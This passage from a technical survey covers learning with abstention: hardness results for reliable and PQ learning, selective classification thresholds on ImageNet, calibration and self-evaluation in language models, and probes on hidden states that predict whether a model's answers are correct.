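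Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that d^Ω(log(1/α)) is unavoidable for statistical query algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the data, not individual examples. This lower bound needs no unproved assumption, but other kinds of algorithm might do better.

Cryptographic lower bounds apply to every algorithm but depend on an assumption. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, assume that no algorithm solves the Learning With Errors problem (LWE) in time 2^(d^(1−c)) for any fixed c > 0. LWE is the problem of telling slightly inaccurate linear equations in a secret vector from random ones. If this assumption holds, no polynomial-time agnostic learner can find a halfspace through the origin whose error is within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of the best.

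Huang and Juba prove the same limit for a task that they too call positive-reliable learning, but their result is compatible with the 2024 algorithm because they define the task differently. They compare the learner with the halfspace whose "yes" answers are most often right, even if some of them are wrong. Under the 2009 definition, the comparison rule must have no false positives, and if a halfspace through the origin meets that condition, the 2024 algorithm can compete with it to this accuracy in polynomial time. Penalising one kind of error more heavily therefore doesn't in itself make learning easy, because the learner must also be allowed to give up when no rule avoids that error.

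None of these lower bounds depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT takes exponential time. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, and hardness results that relied on it lost their support. The speed-up is small. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the exponent falls from order n to order n log log n/√log n. A speed-up of the same form for LWE would not contradict Huang and Juba's assumption, which rules out only exponents such as d^0.99.

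In August 2026, Daniel Simon posted what he claimed was a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which raised doubts about the hardness of LWE. In *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, fprox explains that such an algorithm would threaten LWE-based cryptography. Within weeks, Bernstein (2026) pointed to a computer-checked proof by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry that Simon's algorithm takes exponential time.

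### Test questions unlike the training data

Reliable learners still assume that the test questions come from the same source as the training examples. A system in use often meets questions of a new kind, on which its training says nothing about its accuracy. Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser showed in 2020 that abstention makes a guarantee possible even then. In their model, PQ learning, the learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled questions from an arbitrary test distribution Q. It must ensure that

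- on Q, it answers at most a share ε of all questions wrongly;
- on P, it abstains on at most a share ε of questions.

The learner may have to abstain on every test question if P and Q have nothing in common. The share of test questions it abstains on is at most ε plus the statistical distance between P and Q. For example, if 30% of the test questions are of a kind that never occurs in training and the rest resemble the training questions, it abstains on at most 30% + ε of them. The limit on errors is a share of all test questions, not just those answered, so with ε = 1%, a system that answers only a tenth of the questions could get one in ten of its answers wrong.

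The guarantee requires that the class have limited complexity and contain a rule that gives the correct answers on both P and Q. The learner also needs the unlabelled test questions in advance. The 2020 algorithm looks for rules that fit the training data but disagree with its own classifier on the test questions, and it abstains where they disagree. It relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any data set, which amounts to agnostic learning.

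Kalai and Kanade (2021) showed in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that a reliable learner is enough for PQ learning. Their algorithm trains an ordinary classifier and groups the questions by whether the classifier answers "yes" or "no". Within each group, it trains reliable learners to tell test questions from training questions, and abstains on those that clearly come from the test set. Conversely, any PQ learner yields a reliable learner, so without assumptions about the distribution of inputs, the two tasks are equally hard up to polynomial factors.

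Kalai and Kanade also gave evidence that both tasks are harder than learning from clean labels and easier than agnostic learning:

- A parity rule answers "yes" if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1. With clean labels, simple arithmetic gives the answer to any question that is a combination of earlier ones, and the learner can abstain on the rest. Noisy labels spoil the arithmetic, and several encryption schemes depend on the assumption that no fast method can cope with the noise.
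- A conjunction answers "yes" if every feature on a list is present. It is easy to learn from clean labels. But a PQ learner for conjunctions would also give a way to learn DNF formulas, which answer "yes" if any one of several such lists is complete. Whether a fast algorithm can learn those, even from clean labels, is a long-standing open problem.

Rejecting a whole test set is no easier than picking out the individual questions to decline when the training distribution is arbitrary, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. A learner that rejects a test set has detected a difference from the training data, and their method amplifies that ability until the learner can classify single questions. For halfspaces, both tasks are therefore at least as hard as learning DNF formulas. A richer training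 signal avoids this obstacle. Klivans and colleagues give a fast PQ learner for halfspaces that, before seeing the test set, can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

Assumptions about the training data alone don't remove the difficulty. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) studied rules that answer "yes" only if k halfspaces all do. When the inputs are Gaussian, its negative reliable learner takes time that grows with d as d^O(log(k/ε)). For PQ learning with Gaussian training data and arbitrary test data, statistical query algorithms need d^Ω(1/ε²) time, even with two halfspaces. Kalai and Kanade's equivalence doesn't carry over to this case, because their method trains the reliable learners on a mixture of training and test questions, which need not be Gaussian.

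### Questions that have a proof

In mathematics, recognising the limit of one's knowledge can be harder than finding the answers, even with unlimited computing time. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) considers a consistent theory T, such as standard arithmetic with addition and multiplication, whose axioms a computer can list and which is strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. T proves some sentences, refutes others by proving their negations, and leaves the rest undecided.

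Suppose a program F always halts with "yes", "no" or "abstain". It answers "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, and it may abstain on the undecided ones. The set S of sentences to which F answers "yes" contains every provable sentence and no refutable one, so it separates the two groups. Running F on a sentence shows whether it belongs to S. But logicians have known since the 1950s that no program can decide membership of any set that separates these two groups, so F can't exist.

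The standard proof that no such set exists uses self-reference. Gödel's technique produces a sentence φ that T proves equivalent to "F does not answer yes to φ". F halts on φ, and T can prove what any halting computation outputs. If F answers "yes", T refutes φ, so the answer is an error. If F answers "no" or abstains, T proves φ, so "no" is also an error. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on φ, although φ has a proof.

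A program with no time limit can correctly answer every sentence that T can prove or refute. It goes through all possible proofs one by one, answering "yes" if it finds a proof of the sentence and "no" if it finds a proof of the negation. If the sentence is undecided, the program never stops, and no program can always recognise that a sentence is undecided. Imamura notes that this obstacle disappears for some weaker theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone, in which a program can in principle settle every question.

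The impossibility also depends on requiring F to answer every provable or refutable sentence. A proof search that abstains when it reaches a time limit always halts and never gives a wrong answer. If the sentences come from a fixed distribution, a long enough limit makes the share of provable or refutable sentences it misses smaller than any chosen ε. No computable function of sentence length gives a limit long enough for every such sentence, because a program could use that function to do what F can't. The unavoidable failures may therefore be very rare, like the single marked item that a reliable learner can ignore.

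## Confidence read from outputs, from image classifiers to language models

A neural network's output can serve as a confidence score, even though the network has no list of surviving rules to compare and usually no proof to check. An image classifier computes a raw score for every category, and a final step called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The classifier picks the category with the largest number. That number, the top probability, is the obvious measure of confidence and takes no extra computation. However, Chow's rule needs true probabilities, and a network's numbers can be far from them.

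### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how a classifier can abstain reliably even if its confidence scores aren't true probabilities. Their method, selection with guaranteed risk, takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, a permitted error rate r*, and m labelled examples not used in training. It looks for the lowest confidence threshold at which the error rate on accepted answers is below r*, with a margin to allow for chance in the sample.

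The method sorts the examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. Suppose n examples lie above it and the classifier gets e of them wrong. The method then solves for b in

Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ/k.

The left side is the probability of seeing at most e errors in n answers if the true error rate is b. If b is below r*, the method tries a lower threshold next, and otherwise a higher one. The search halves the range each time, so it takes k = log₂ m steps, rounded up. Dividing δ by k keeps the chance that any of the k bounds is wrong below δ. With 25,000 examples and δ = 0.1%, a thousand accepted answers with no errors give an upper bound of 0.96% on the error rate.

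Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They set δ to 0.1% and used about 25,000 images to choose each threshold and about 25,000 others to test it.

| Permitted error rate | Coverage, VGG-16 network | Coverage, ResNet-50 network | Actual error rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 42.8% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
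| 10% | 59.5% | 65.0% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 19.6% |
| 25% | 91.2% | 96.1% | 24.5% |

Under the more lenient "top-5" standard, where an answer counts as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses, ResNet-50 covered 59% of images with a permitted error rate of 2%.

The guarantee holds however bad the confidence score is, because a bad score only reduces coverage or leaves the method unable to reach r*. But the guarantee applies to the average over all accepted images, so one category can have a much higher error rate than another. It also no longer holds if the images start coming from a different source.

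This kind of abstention needs little extra data. The method learns a single number, which took 25,000 labelled images, compared with about 1.28 million for training the classifier. Using more computation for the confidence score didn't help. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, its error rate was above 20%, compared with 10% for the top probability.

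Geifman and El-Yaniv suggested that training the classifier and the selection rule together might work better. Researchers have since tried this, for example by giving the network an extra "abstain" output or a separate branch that learns which images to accept. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found no overall winner. Most differences were not statistically significant.

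### Whether accurate classifiers rank their errors better

Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers and found almost no relationship between a classifier's accuracy and how well its confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. The AUROC for this ranking ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, and its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.03. If self-assessment drew on the same knowledge as answering, the more accurate classifiers should have been better at this ranking.

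Some families of similar networks show strong correlations between accuracy and AUROC that don't appear in the overall figure, some positive and some negative. The correlation was 0.84 among 31 vision transformers of one group and −0.70 among 15 EfficientNetV2 networks. The largest EfficientNetV2 is more accurate overall than a small vision transformer called ViT-B/32-SAM, but no confidence threshold gives it more than 95% accuracy on the images it answers. The small transformer exceeds 95% at any threshold where it answers fewer than half of the images. The best transformer in the study reached 99% accuracy while answering 47% of the images.

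The training signal seems to matter a great deal. In distillation, a network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher network, which carry more information than labels alone. Among 28 XCiT networks trained without distillation, AUROC fell as accuracy rose (correlation −0.68), while among 28 distilled ones the two rose together (correlation 0.60). Distillation improved AUROC in nearly all the matched pairs that Galil and colleagues compared, even when the teacher had a lower AUROC than the student. They could not explain why. Pretraining on a larger set of images made little difference to AUROC and sometimes lowered it.

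AUROC may understate what accurate classifiers gain. Ding and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that if a classifier began to get its least confident right answers wrong, with its confidence unchanged, its AUROC could rise. Likewise, a classifier that improves by correcting its least confident errors is left with the errors that are hardest to spot. Galil and colleagues reply that real networks don't change so conveniently, and that the classifier with the highest AUROC in their study was also the fourth most accurate. Even so, when two classifiers make different errors, AUROC tests their self-assessment on different problems, so the correlation of 0.03 can't show that their knowledge is irrelevant to it, only that higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring a better ranking.

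### The gap to an ideal ranking

About three quarters of ResNet-50's answers on ImageNet are right. With an ideal ranking, it could therefore answer about three quarters of the images without error, but in fact it makes almost 10% errors when it answers 65% of them. Rabanser and Papernot call this shortfall the selective classification gap. At coverage c, it is the best accuracy that an ideal ranking would allow, given the classifier's overall accuracy, minus the accuracy it actually has on the images it answers. They attribute it to five sources:

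- Some inputs are ambiguous. A blurred photograph may show either of two animals, and no score computed from the photograph can tell which answer will count as right.
- The classifier may be too simple to represent the best rule.
- The confidence score may put answers in the wrong order, even given what the input reveals.
- A finite test set makes the measured gap differ from the true one by chance.
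- Training may stop short of the best available network, or the test inputs may differ from the training inputs.

In the experiments, the gap was larger for smaller networks and for images on which human labellers disagreed, and it grew as the images became more severely corrupted.

Rabanser and Papernot add these terms up into an upper bound on the gap, but the bound fails as stated. A classifier that always answers "yes" is a counterexample when the correct answer is "yes" for a random 10% of questions. Their terms add up to 10 percentage points, because the term for an overly simple classifier is zero, but the gap at 10% coverage is 90 points. The list is still a good guide to where a gap might come from.

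The gap divides exactly into two parts. The first is the accuracy that would still be missing if the answers were ranked by their true chance of being right, given the input. No score based on the input could remove this part. The rest is ranking error. If the labels contain no noise and the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, each answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so the whole gap is ranking error.

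That makes the ideal ranking a very demanding standard, because producing it on yes/no questions comes close to knowing every answer. Some apparent ranking error therefore comes from missing knowledge of the subject, which better use of the existing outputs can't supply.

### Why rescaling cannot repair a bad order

Suppose a classifier gives 60% confidence to a right answer and 80% to a wrong one. Relabelling 60% as 30% and 80% as 40% may improve calibration, but the wrong answer still ranks higher. After any rescaling that preserves the order, the classifier accepts the same answers at a given coverage, so the gap stays the same. Methods that sort confidence values into bins can widen the gap, because they give every answer in a bin the same value and lose the order within the bin.

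The most common repair, temperature scaling, is a partial exception. It divides all the raw scores by a constant T before softmax turns them into probabilities. With two categories this preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, but with three or more it can change it. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one image has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. With T = 1 their top probabilities are 57.6% and 51.2%, so the first image ranks higher. With T = 3 they are 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second ranks higher. The first image has two scores moderately close to its top score, while the second has one very close. Raising T reverses their order because it gives less weight to how close the second-highest score is and more to how many other categories are competing.

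Studies disagree on how much this helps. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC, mainly for networks whose best T was below 1. Rabanser and Papernot found the gap largely unchanged. They argue that reversals are rare because the curves for two images cross only at isolated temperatures, but this doesn't establish rarity, since the order stays reversed after a crossing until the curves cross again. The number of categories may explain part of the disagreement. ImageNet has 1,000, while the image sets on which Rabanser and Papernot compared calibration methods have 10, 100 and 196.

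Larger improvements need new information about which answers are right. In Rabanser and Papernot's comparison, averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, but it took about five times the computation. Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small network to predict errors from a classifier's internal features, an approach that resembles the probes later used on language models. This network improved on the classifier's own confidence on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, though there was little room for improvement on the easier CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 result shows that the classifier's internal features contained information about its errors that its top probability didn't reflect.

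Rabanser and Papernot also applied their analysis to two sizes of Gemma 3, a language model from Google. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy rose from 59.6% for the model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to 74.5% for the one with 12 billion. The area of the gap over all coverages fell from 0.107 to 0.082, but this area depends on accuracy as well as self-assessment. For a model with accuracy a that ranks its answers at random, it equals −a ln a, which is 0.308 for the smaller model and 0.219 for the larger one. The measured gaps are 35% and 37% of these values. On a second exam, both percentages are 35%. The larger model's gap therefore shrank about as much as would be expected from its higher accuracy alone.

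### Language models choosing between options

Early results for language models were discouraging. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on questions with a set of candidate answers. They measured a model's confidence in each candidate as the probability it gave to that candidate's wording, divided by the total for all the candidates. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, a version of T5 trained to answer questions gave almost 100% to "respiration" instead of the correct answer, "photosynthesis".

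Jiang and colleagues measured expected calibration error by grouping candidate answers by confidence and averaging the absolute difference between each group's confidence and its share of right answers. On a hard exam, the question-answering version of T5 with 3 billion parameters had an accuracy of 43.7% and a calibration error of 0.222. Further training on comparisons between candidates, followed by temperature scaling, cut the error to 0.075 and left accuracy at 43.1%, so calibration could improve without a gain in knowledge. They did not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so we can't tell from their result how many errors the models could have avoided by abstaining.

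Part of the problem was that the probability of a string of words mixes confidence in the answer with confidence in the phrasing. In one example, the model gave a probability of 4% to "devoted", the correct description of a character, and 94% to "dedicated".

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this by showing the model all the options labelled with letters and reading only the probability of each letter. They tested Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In this format, the largest model was well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests, including one designed around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

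Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened calibration and sharply reduced accuracy. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and twenty solved examples in the prompt did not help. A model choosing among listed answers only has to judge which is most plausible, but to use "none of the above" correctly it has to judge whether any of them is right. The 52-billion-parameter model did better when it was given a single proposed answer and asked whether that answer was true or false. On these questions it was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

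Kadavath and colleagues found no visible correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, although both improved with model size. This is possible because a model can be perfectly calibrated on a subject even when its answers are no better than guesses. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones better on subjects where it is more accurate.

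### Judging an answer after giving it

Kadavath and colleagues then had the models judge their own answers. A second prompt asked the model whether its answer was true, and the probability it gave to "true" is called P(True). The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, predicting the last word of a passage, mathematical word problems and writing short programs.

Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging options written by people, because it already assigned its own answers enough probability to produce them. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so most of the benefit, as with temperature scaling, was to the scale of the confidence scores rather than their ranking.

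Extra computation helped more, by letting the model see five answers it had produced for the same question before it judged a proposed answer. If two of the five name Thomas Jefferson as the third US president and the others each name someone different, the disagreement is evidence against the proposed answer "James Monroe". This improved performance considerably on questions with short answers, but less on programs and written-out mathematics, possibly because two correct solutions can look quite different.

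Self-assessment improved with model size on most measures. Answers that the largest model rated more than 50% likely to be correct were right much more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues infer that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

The growing difference is weak evidence for that inference, because it can arise without any improvement in checking. Suppose a checker always accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 10% of a model's answers are right, then 31% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 21 percentage points. If 40% of its answers are right, the same checker raises that to 73%, a gain of 33 points. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size could judge small models' answers more easily than large models' answers. As models improve, their remaining errors become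 more plausible, so a larger model's answers are harder for it to check.

### Judging a question before answering it

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers a question, of the probability that it will answer correctly. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and recorded the share of right answers. They then added an output to the model and trained the whole network to predict that share from the question alone. If the model answered a question correctly 20 times out of 30, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know".

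The target is the chance of answering correctly, which doesn't always require knowledge. For example, Kadavath and colleagues discuss a question where any composite number between 1 and 100 is a correct answer. A model that picks whole numbers in that range at random will be right about three quarters of the time.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.864. It transferred unevenly to other subjects. The table shows results for the 52-billion-parameter model after training P(IK) either on trivia alone or on the first four subjects listed. A question counts as known if the model answers it correctly in more than half of its tries.

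| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four subjects | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

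After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked the arithmetic questions very well but was badly calibrated. A record of the model's arithmetic results could have easily corrected the calibration. On passages, both ranking and calibration were poor. P(IK) was low almost everywhere, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by reporting 50% for every question. Adding passages to the training data fixed most of this. The Brier scores for word problems are misleadingly good, because the model failed nearly all of them and low confidence was usually right.

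Transfer improved with model size. Training on four subjects also raised the AUROC on word problems, which were in neither training set, but the model went from underconfident to overconfident on them. A developer who trains P(IK) on some subjects therefore can't assume that a threshold chosen on those subjects will give the same error rate on others.

P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is for models in general rather than what this particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different texts. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, and training on a model's own record gave only a small advantage over training on the other's, so much of the signal could be general difficulty. General difficulty would be easier to learn, since a rule such as "questions about obscure people are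 hard" can apply to many models, but it would miss the facts that one particular model lacks.

P(IK) can't reflect only a question's general difficulty, though. It rose when the prompt included a text containing the answer to a trivia question, or a useful hint for a word problem, although the training had used neither. The estimate evidently depends on the rest of the prompt as well as on the question.

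### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Other tests of self-knowledge use questions that have no known answer. Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built a set called SelfAware from 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. The unanswerable ones include predictions about the future, matters of taste and open philosophical problems. Models were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions on which a model expressed uncertainty with the share of its expressions of uncertainty that were justified. GPT-4 was the best-scoring model, with 75.5%, against 84.9% for people. A program that expressed uncertainty about everything would score 47%.

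The main objection to SelfAware as a test of self-knowledge is that nobody can answer its unanswerable questions, so the right response doesn't depend on the model. A small text classifier could learn to recognise these questions without any information about what the model knows. The scoring would also give full marks to a model that confidently gave a wrong answer to every answerable question, as long as it abstained on the rest, and would take marks from a model that admitted not knowing an answerable fact.

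SelfAware tests whether questions can be answered, while P(True) and P(IK) concern whether a model answers correctly, and a score can track one without the other. *Two Axes* (July 2026) found that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones but barely separates wrong answers from unanswerable questions. Suppose a model has 90% confidence in every right answer. Its confidence in wrong answers is 30% half the time and 50% the other half, with the same split for its replies to unanswerable questions. The AUROC is then 1 for right against wrong answers and 0.5 for wrong answers against unanswerable questions.

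One reason may be that confidence often comes from comparing candidates. When several seem about equally plausible, each gets a low probability, whether or not one of them is right. The trouble Kadavath and colleagues had with "none of the above" fits this explanation. With image classifiers, too, the best score for one task may not suit the other. Monte Carlo dropout was worse than the top probability at finding errors on familiar categories, but Galil and colleagues report that it did well at detecting images from categories the network had never seen.

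If the system only has to decide whether to answer, the overlap does no harm. In the invented case, a system with a 60% threshold withholds every wrong answer and declines every unanswerable question. A system that can consult a library or a stronger model has to distinguish questions it would get wrong from unanswerable ones, because searching may turn up a fact it lacks but will never answer a question like how many hairs Caesar had.

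## Reading knowledge limits from hidden states, since 2023

A probe needs far less training than P(IK), for which Kadavath and colleagues trained a whole network. Probing leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its hidden states.

### Building a correctness probe

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest recipes:

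1. Collect questions with short answers that a program can check. They took 60,000 from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They avoided multiple choice, where lucky guesses look like knowledge.
2. Give each question to the model and save the hidden state at the question's last token (a token is a word or part of a word). At that point the model has read the whole question but written nothing. They saved this state at every second layer of small models and every fourth layer of large ones.
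3. Let the model answer, and mark the answer right or wrong against the reference.
4. Average the hidden states for the questions answered correctly, μ_right, and those for the rest, μ_wrong. The difference between the averages, w = μ_right − μ_wrong, gives the direction that separates the two groups.
5. Choose the layer where this direction works best, using questions set aside for the purpose. Early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network.
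6. Test the direction on new questions, including questions on other subjects, without training it again.

If h is the hidden state for a new question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages, the question's score is

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖.

Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If μ_right is (3, 1) and μ_wrong is (1, 1), then w is (2, 0) and μ is (2, 1). A question with the hidden state (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. Its second entry doesn't affect the score because μ_right and μ_wrong have the same second entry.

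Many studies instead use logistic regression, which fits the weights that best predict the marks. They also often read the hidden state at a later position. According to *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), the most common choice is the last token of the answer, where the probe can use information about the particular answer as well as the question.

Probes need little data. Cencerrado and colleagues' probe performed well after 160 marked questions, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. Training took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. For trivia, recognising a model's limits takes far fewer examples than teaching it the facts. But the probe relies on features that the model took its entire training to develop, so these figures cover only the extra data and computation needed to add self-assessment to an existing model.

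### First claims, 2023 and 2024

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier that used a model's hidden states, as it read or wrote a statement, to estimate whether the statement was true. The classifier was a small neural network, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). They trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, using hidden states from five layers of each of two models. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an average accuracy between 71% and 83%. Half of the test statements were true, so guessing would give 50%.

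Despite its title, this work provides little evidence on whether recognising one's limits is easier than knowing the answer. Judging whether a statement is true requires knowing the fact, so a model that doesn't know the answer should fail this test even if it can recognise that it doesn't know.

A year later, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, addressed the boundary of knowledge more directly by estimating how much a model knows about a person or thing from the name alone. The model read a sentence such as "This document describes Napoleon", and they averaged its hidden states at the end of the name over three layers, about three quarters of the way through the network. From this average, a probe predicted what share of questions about Napoleon the model would answer correctly. They used 3,472 subjects with about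 five questions each, and tested the probe on subjects absent from its training.

Across six models, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.68. The number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page, a measure of fame, had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32. After further training on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, predicted accuracy rose for those subjects and tended to fall for others, which would not happen if the probe recognised only famous names.

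Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer freely and found that the signal is strongest at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROCs for two of their four models.

| Source of the score | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
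|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Reading the hidden states after the answer, rather than at the end of the question, helps much more in mathematics than in trivia. These models always chose the most probable next token, so the question already determined the answer in both cases. A likely reason for the difference is that a model may have recalled a trivia fact by the end of the question, but has not yet done the working for a mathematics problem.

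The probes did not carry over between tasks that need different skills. For instance, a probe trained on factual questions was no better at judging the model's answers in sentiment analysis than the model's output probabilities were. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several internal markers of truth, specific to particular skills, rather than a universal one.

### Right answers behind wrong ones

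Orgad and colleagues also found cases in which a model consistently gave a wrong answer even though its hidden states distinguished the right answer from the wrong ones. If this is common, some errors come from a failure to express knowledge rather than a lack of it.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured how often a model's middle layers favour the right first token of an answer when its output favours a wrong one. They put 500 factual questions, such as where a person was born, to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model's output favoured a wrong first token, they checked whether its middle layers favoured the right one over up to eight decoys, taken from the answers to other questions of the same kind. By chance, the right token would beat eight decoys one time in nine.

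A trained probe picked out the right token in 27% to 31% of these failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained with random tokens marked as right. The middle layers therefore contain evidence for the right answer in a minority of failures. It is less clear which failures these are, because two other ways of reading the same layers gave similar or somewhat higher rates but often flagged different questions. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures.

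Having such evidence is much less than being able to answer. The test supplies the right token and only checks whether it scores higher than a few alternatives, whereas the model has to find it among its whole vocabulary. Ruscio and Thompson also edited the final hidden state to give the right token as much support as it has in typical successes. This ranked the token first in 83% to 92% of failures, but at most 38% of the complete answers were then right. Failures with a readable answer were no easier to repair than the others. The edit also requires already knowing the answer.

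Correctness probes also depend on outside knowledge, because researchers can't tell which direction in the hidden states means "right" without answers marked right or wrong. The model benefits from that direction only if its later layers have learned to respond to it.

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, found a gap between detecting errors and fixing them in mathematics. They had a model pause during a solution and write a question about what it was missing. A probe that compared the hidden states before and after this question could predict whether the solution would succeed. They used the probe to decide when the model should get an answer to its question, usually from another copy of itself, and rewrite the doubtful step. These interventions were as likely to spoil a correct solution as to fix a wrong one.

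### From trivia to mathematics and code

Cencerrado and colleagues tested how well a direction learned from trivia carries over to other subjects. In six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they compared this probe with the confidence the model stated in words and with a text classifier. The classifier was trained on the same marks, but its only input was a numerical summary of the question computed by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

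| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

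On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so developers who only need to predict failures on familiar kinds of question may not need hidden states. The probe was clearly better on new subjects. Excluding word problems, it beat both rivals in 22 of 24 comparisons. The exceptions were the 70-billion-parameter model's stated confidence on arithmetic and the text classifier's predictions for one model on Olympic medals. The text classifier had apparently learned which kinds of trivia question are hard, which helps little with questions about cities or arithmetic.

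None of the methods could predict success on the word problems, and training on more trivia questions did not help. Probes trained on each set of questions worked reasonably well on that same set, so the methods failed to transfer, which does not prove that the signal is missing. The directions learned from the smaller sets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that each relied partly on clues specific to its subject.

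Some models replied "I don't know" to a few questions without being asked to abstain. Those questions had lower probe scores than those the models tried to answer and got wrong. Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe's direction measures confidence. But they had marked the "I don't know" replies as wrong when training the probe, so the probe may partly have learned to predict those replies.

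Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems, again reading the hidden state before the model wrote anything. The AUROC in mathematics was around 0.8 for several models. They also tested how longer reasoning affects the signal, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort. In the next table, the model answers each problem five times and a majority vote decides. The last three columns are AUROCs.

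| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Small neural network probe | Words of the question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

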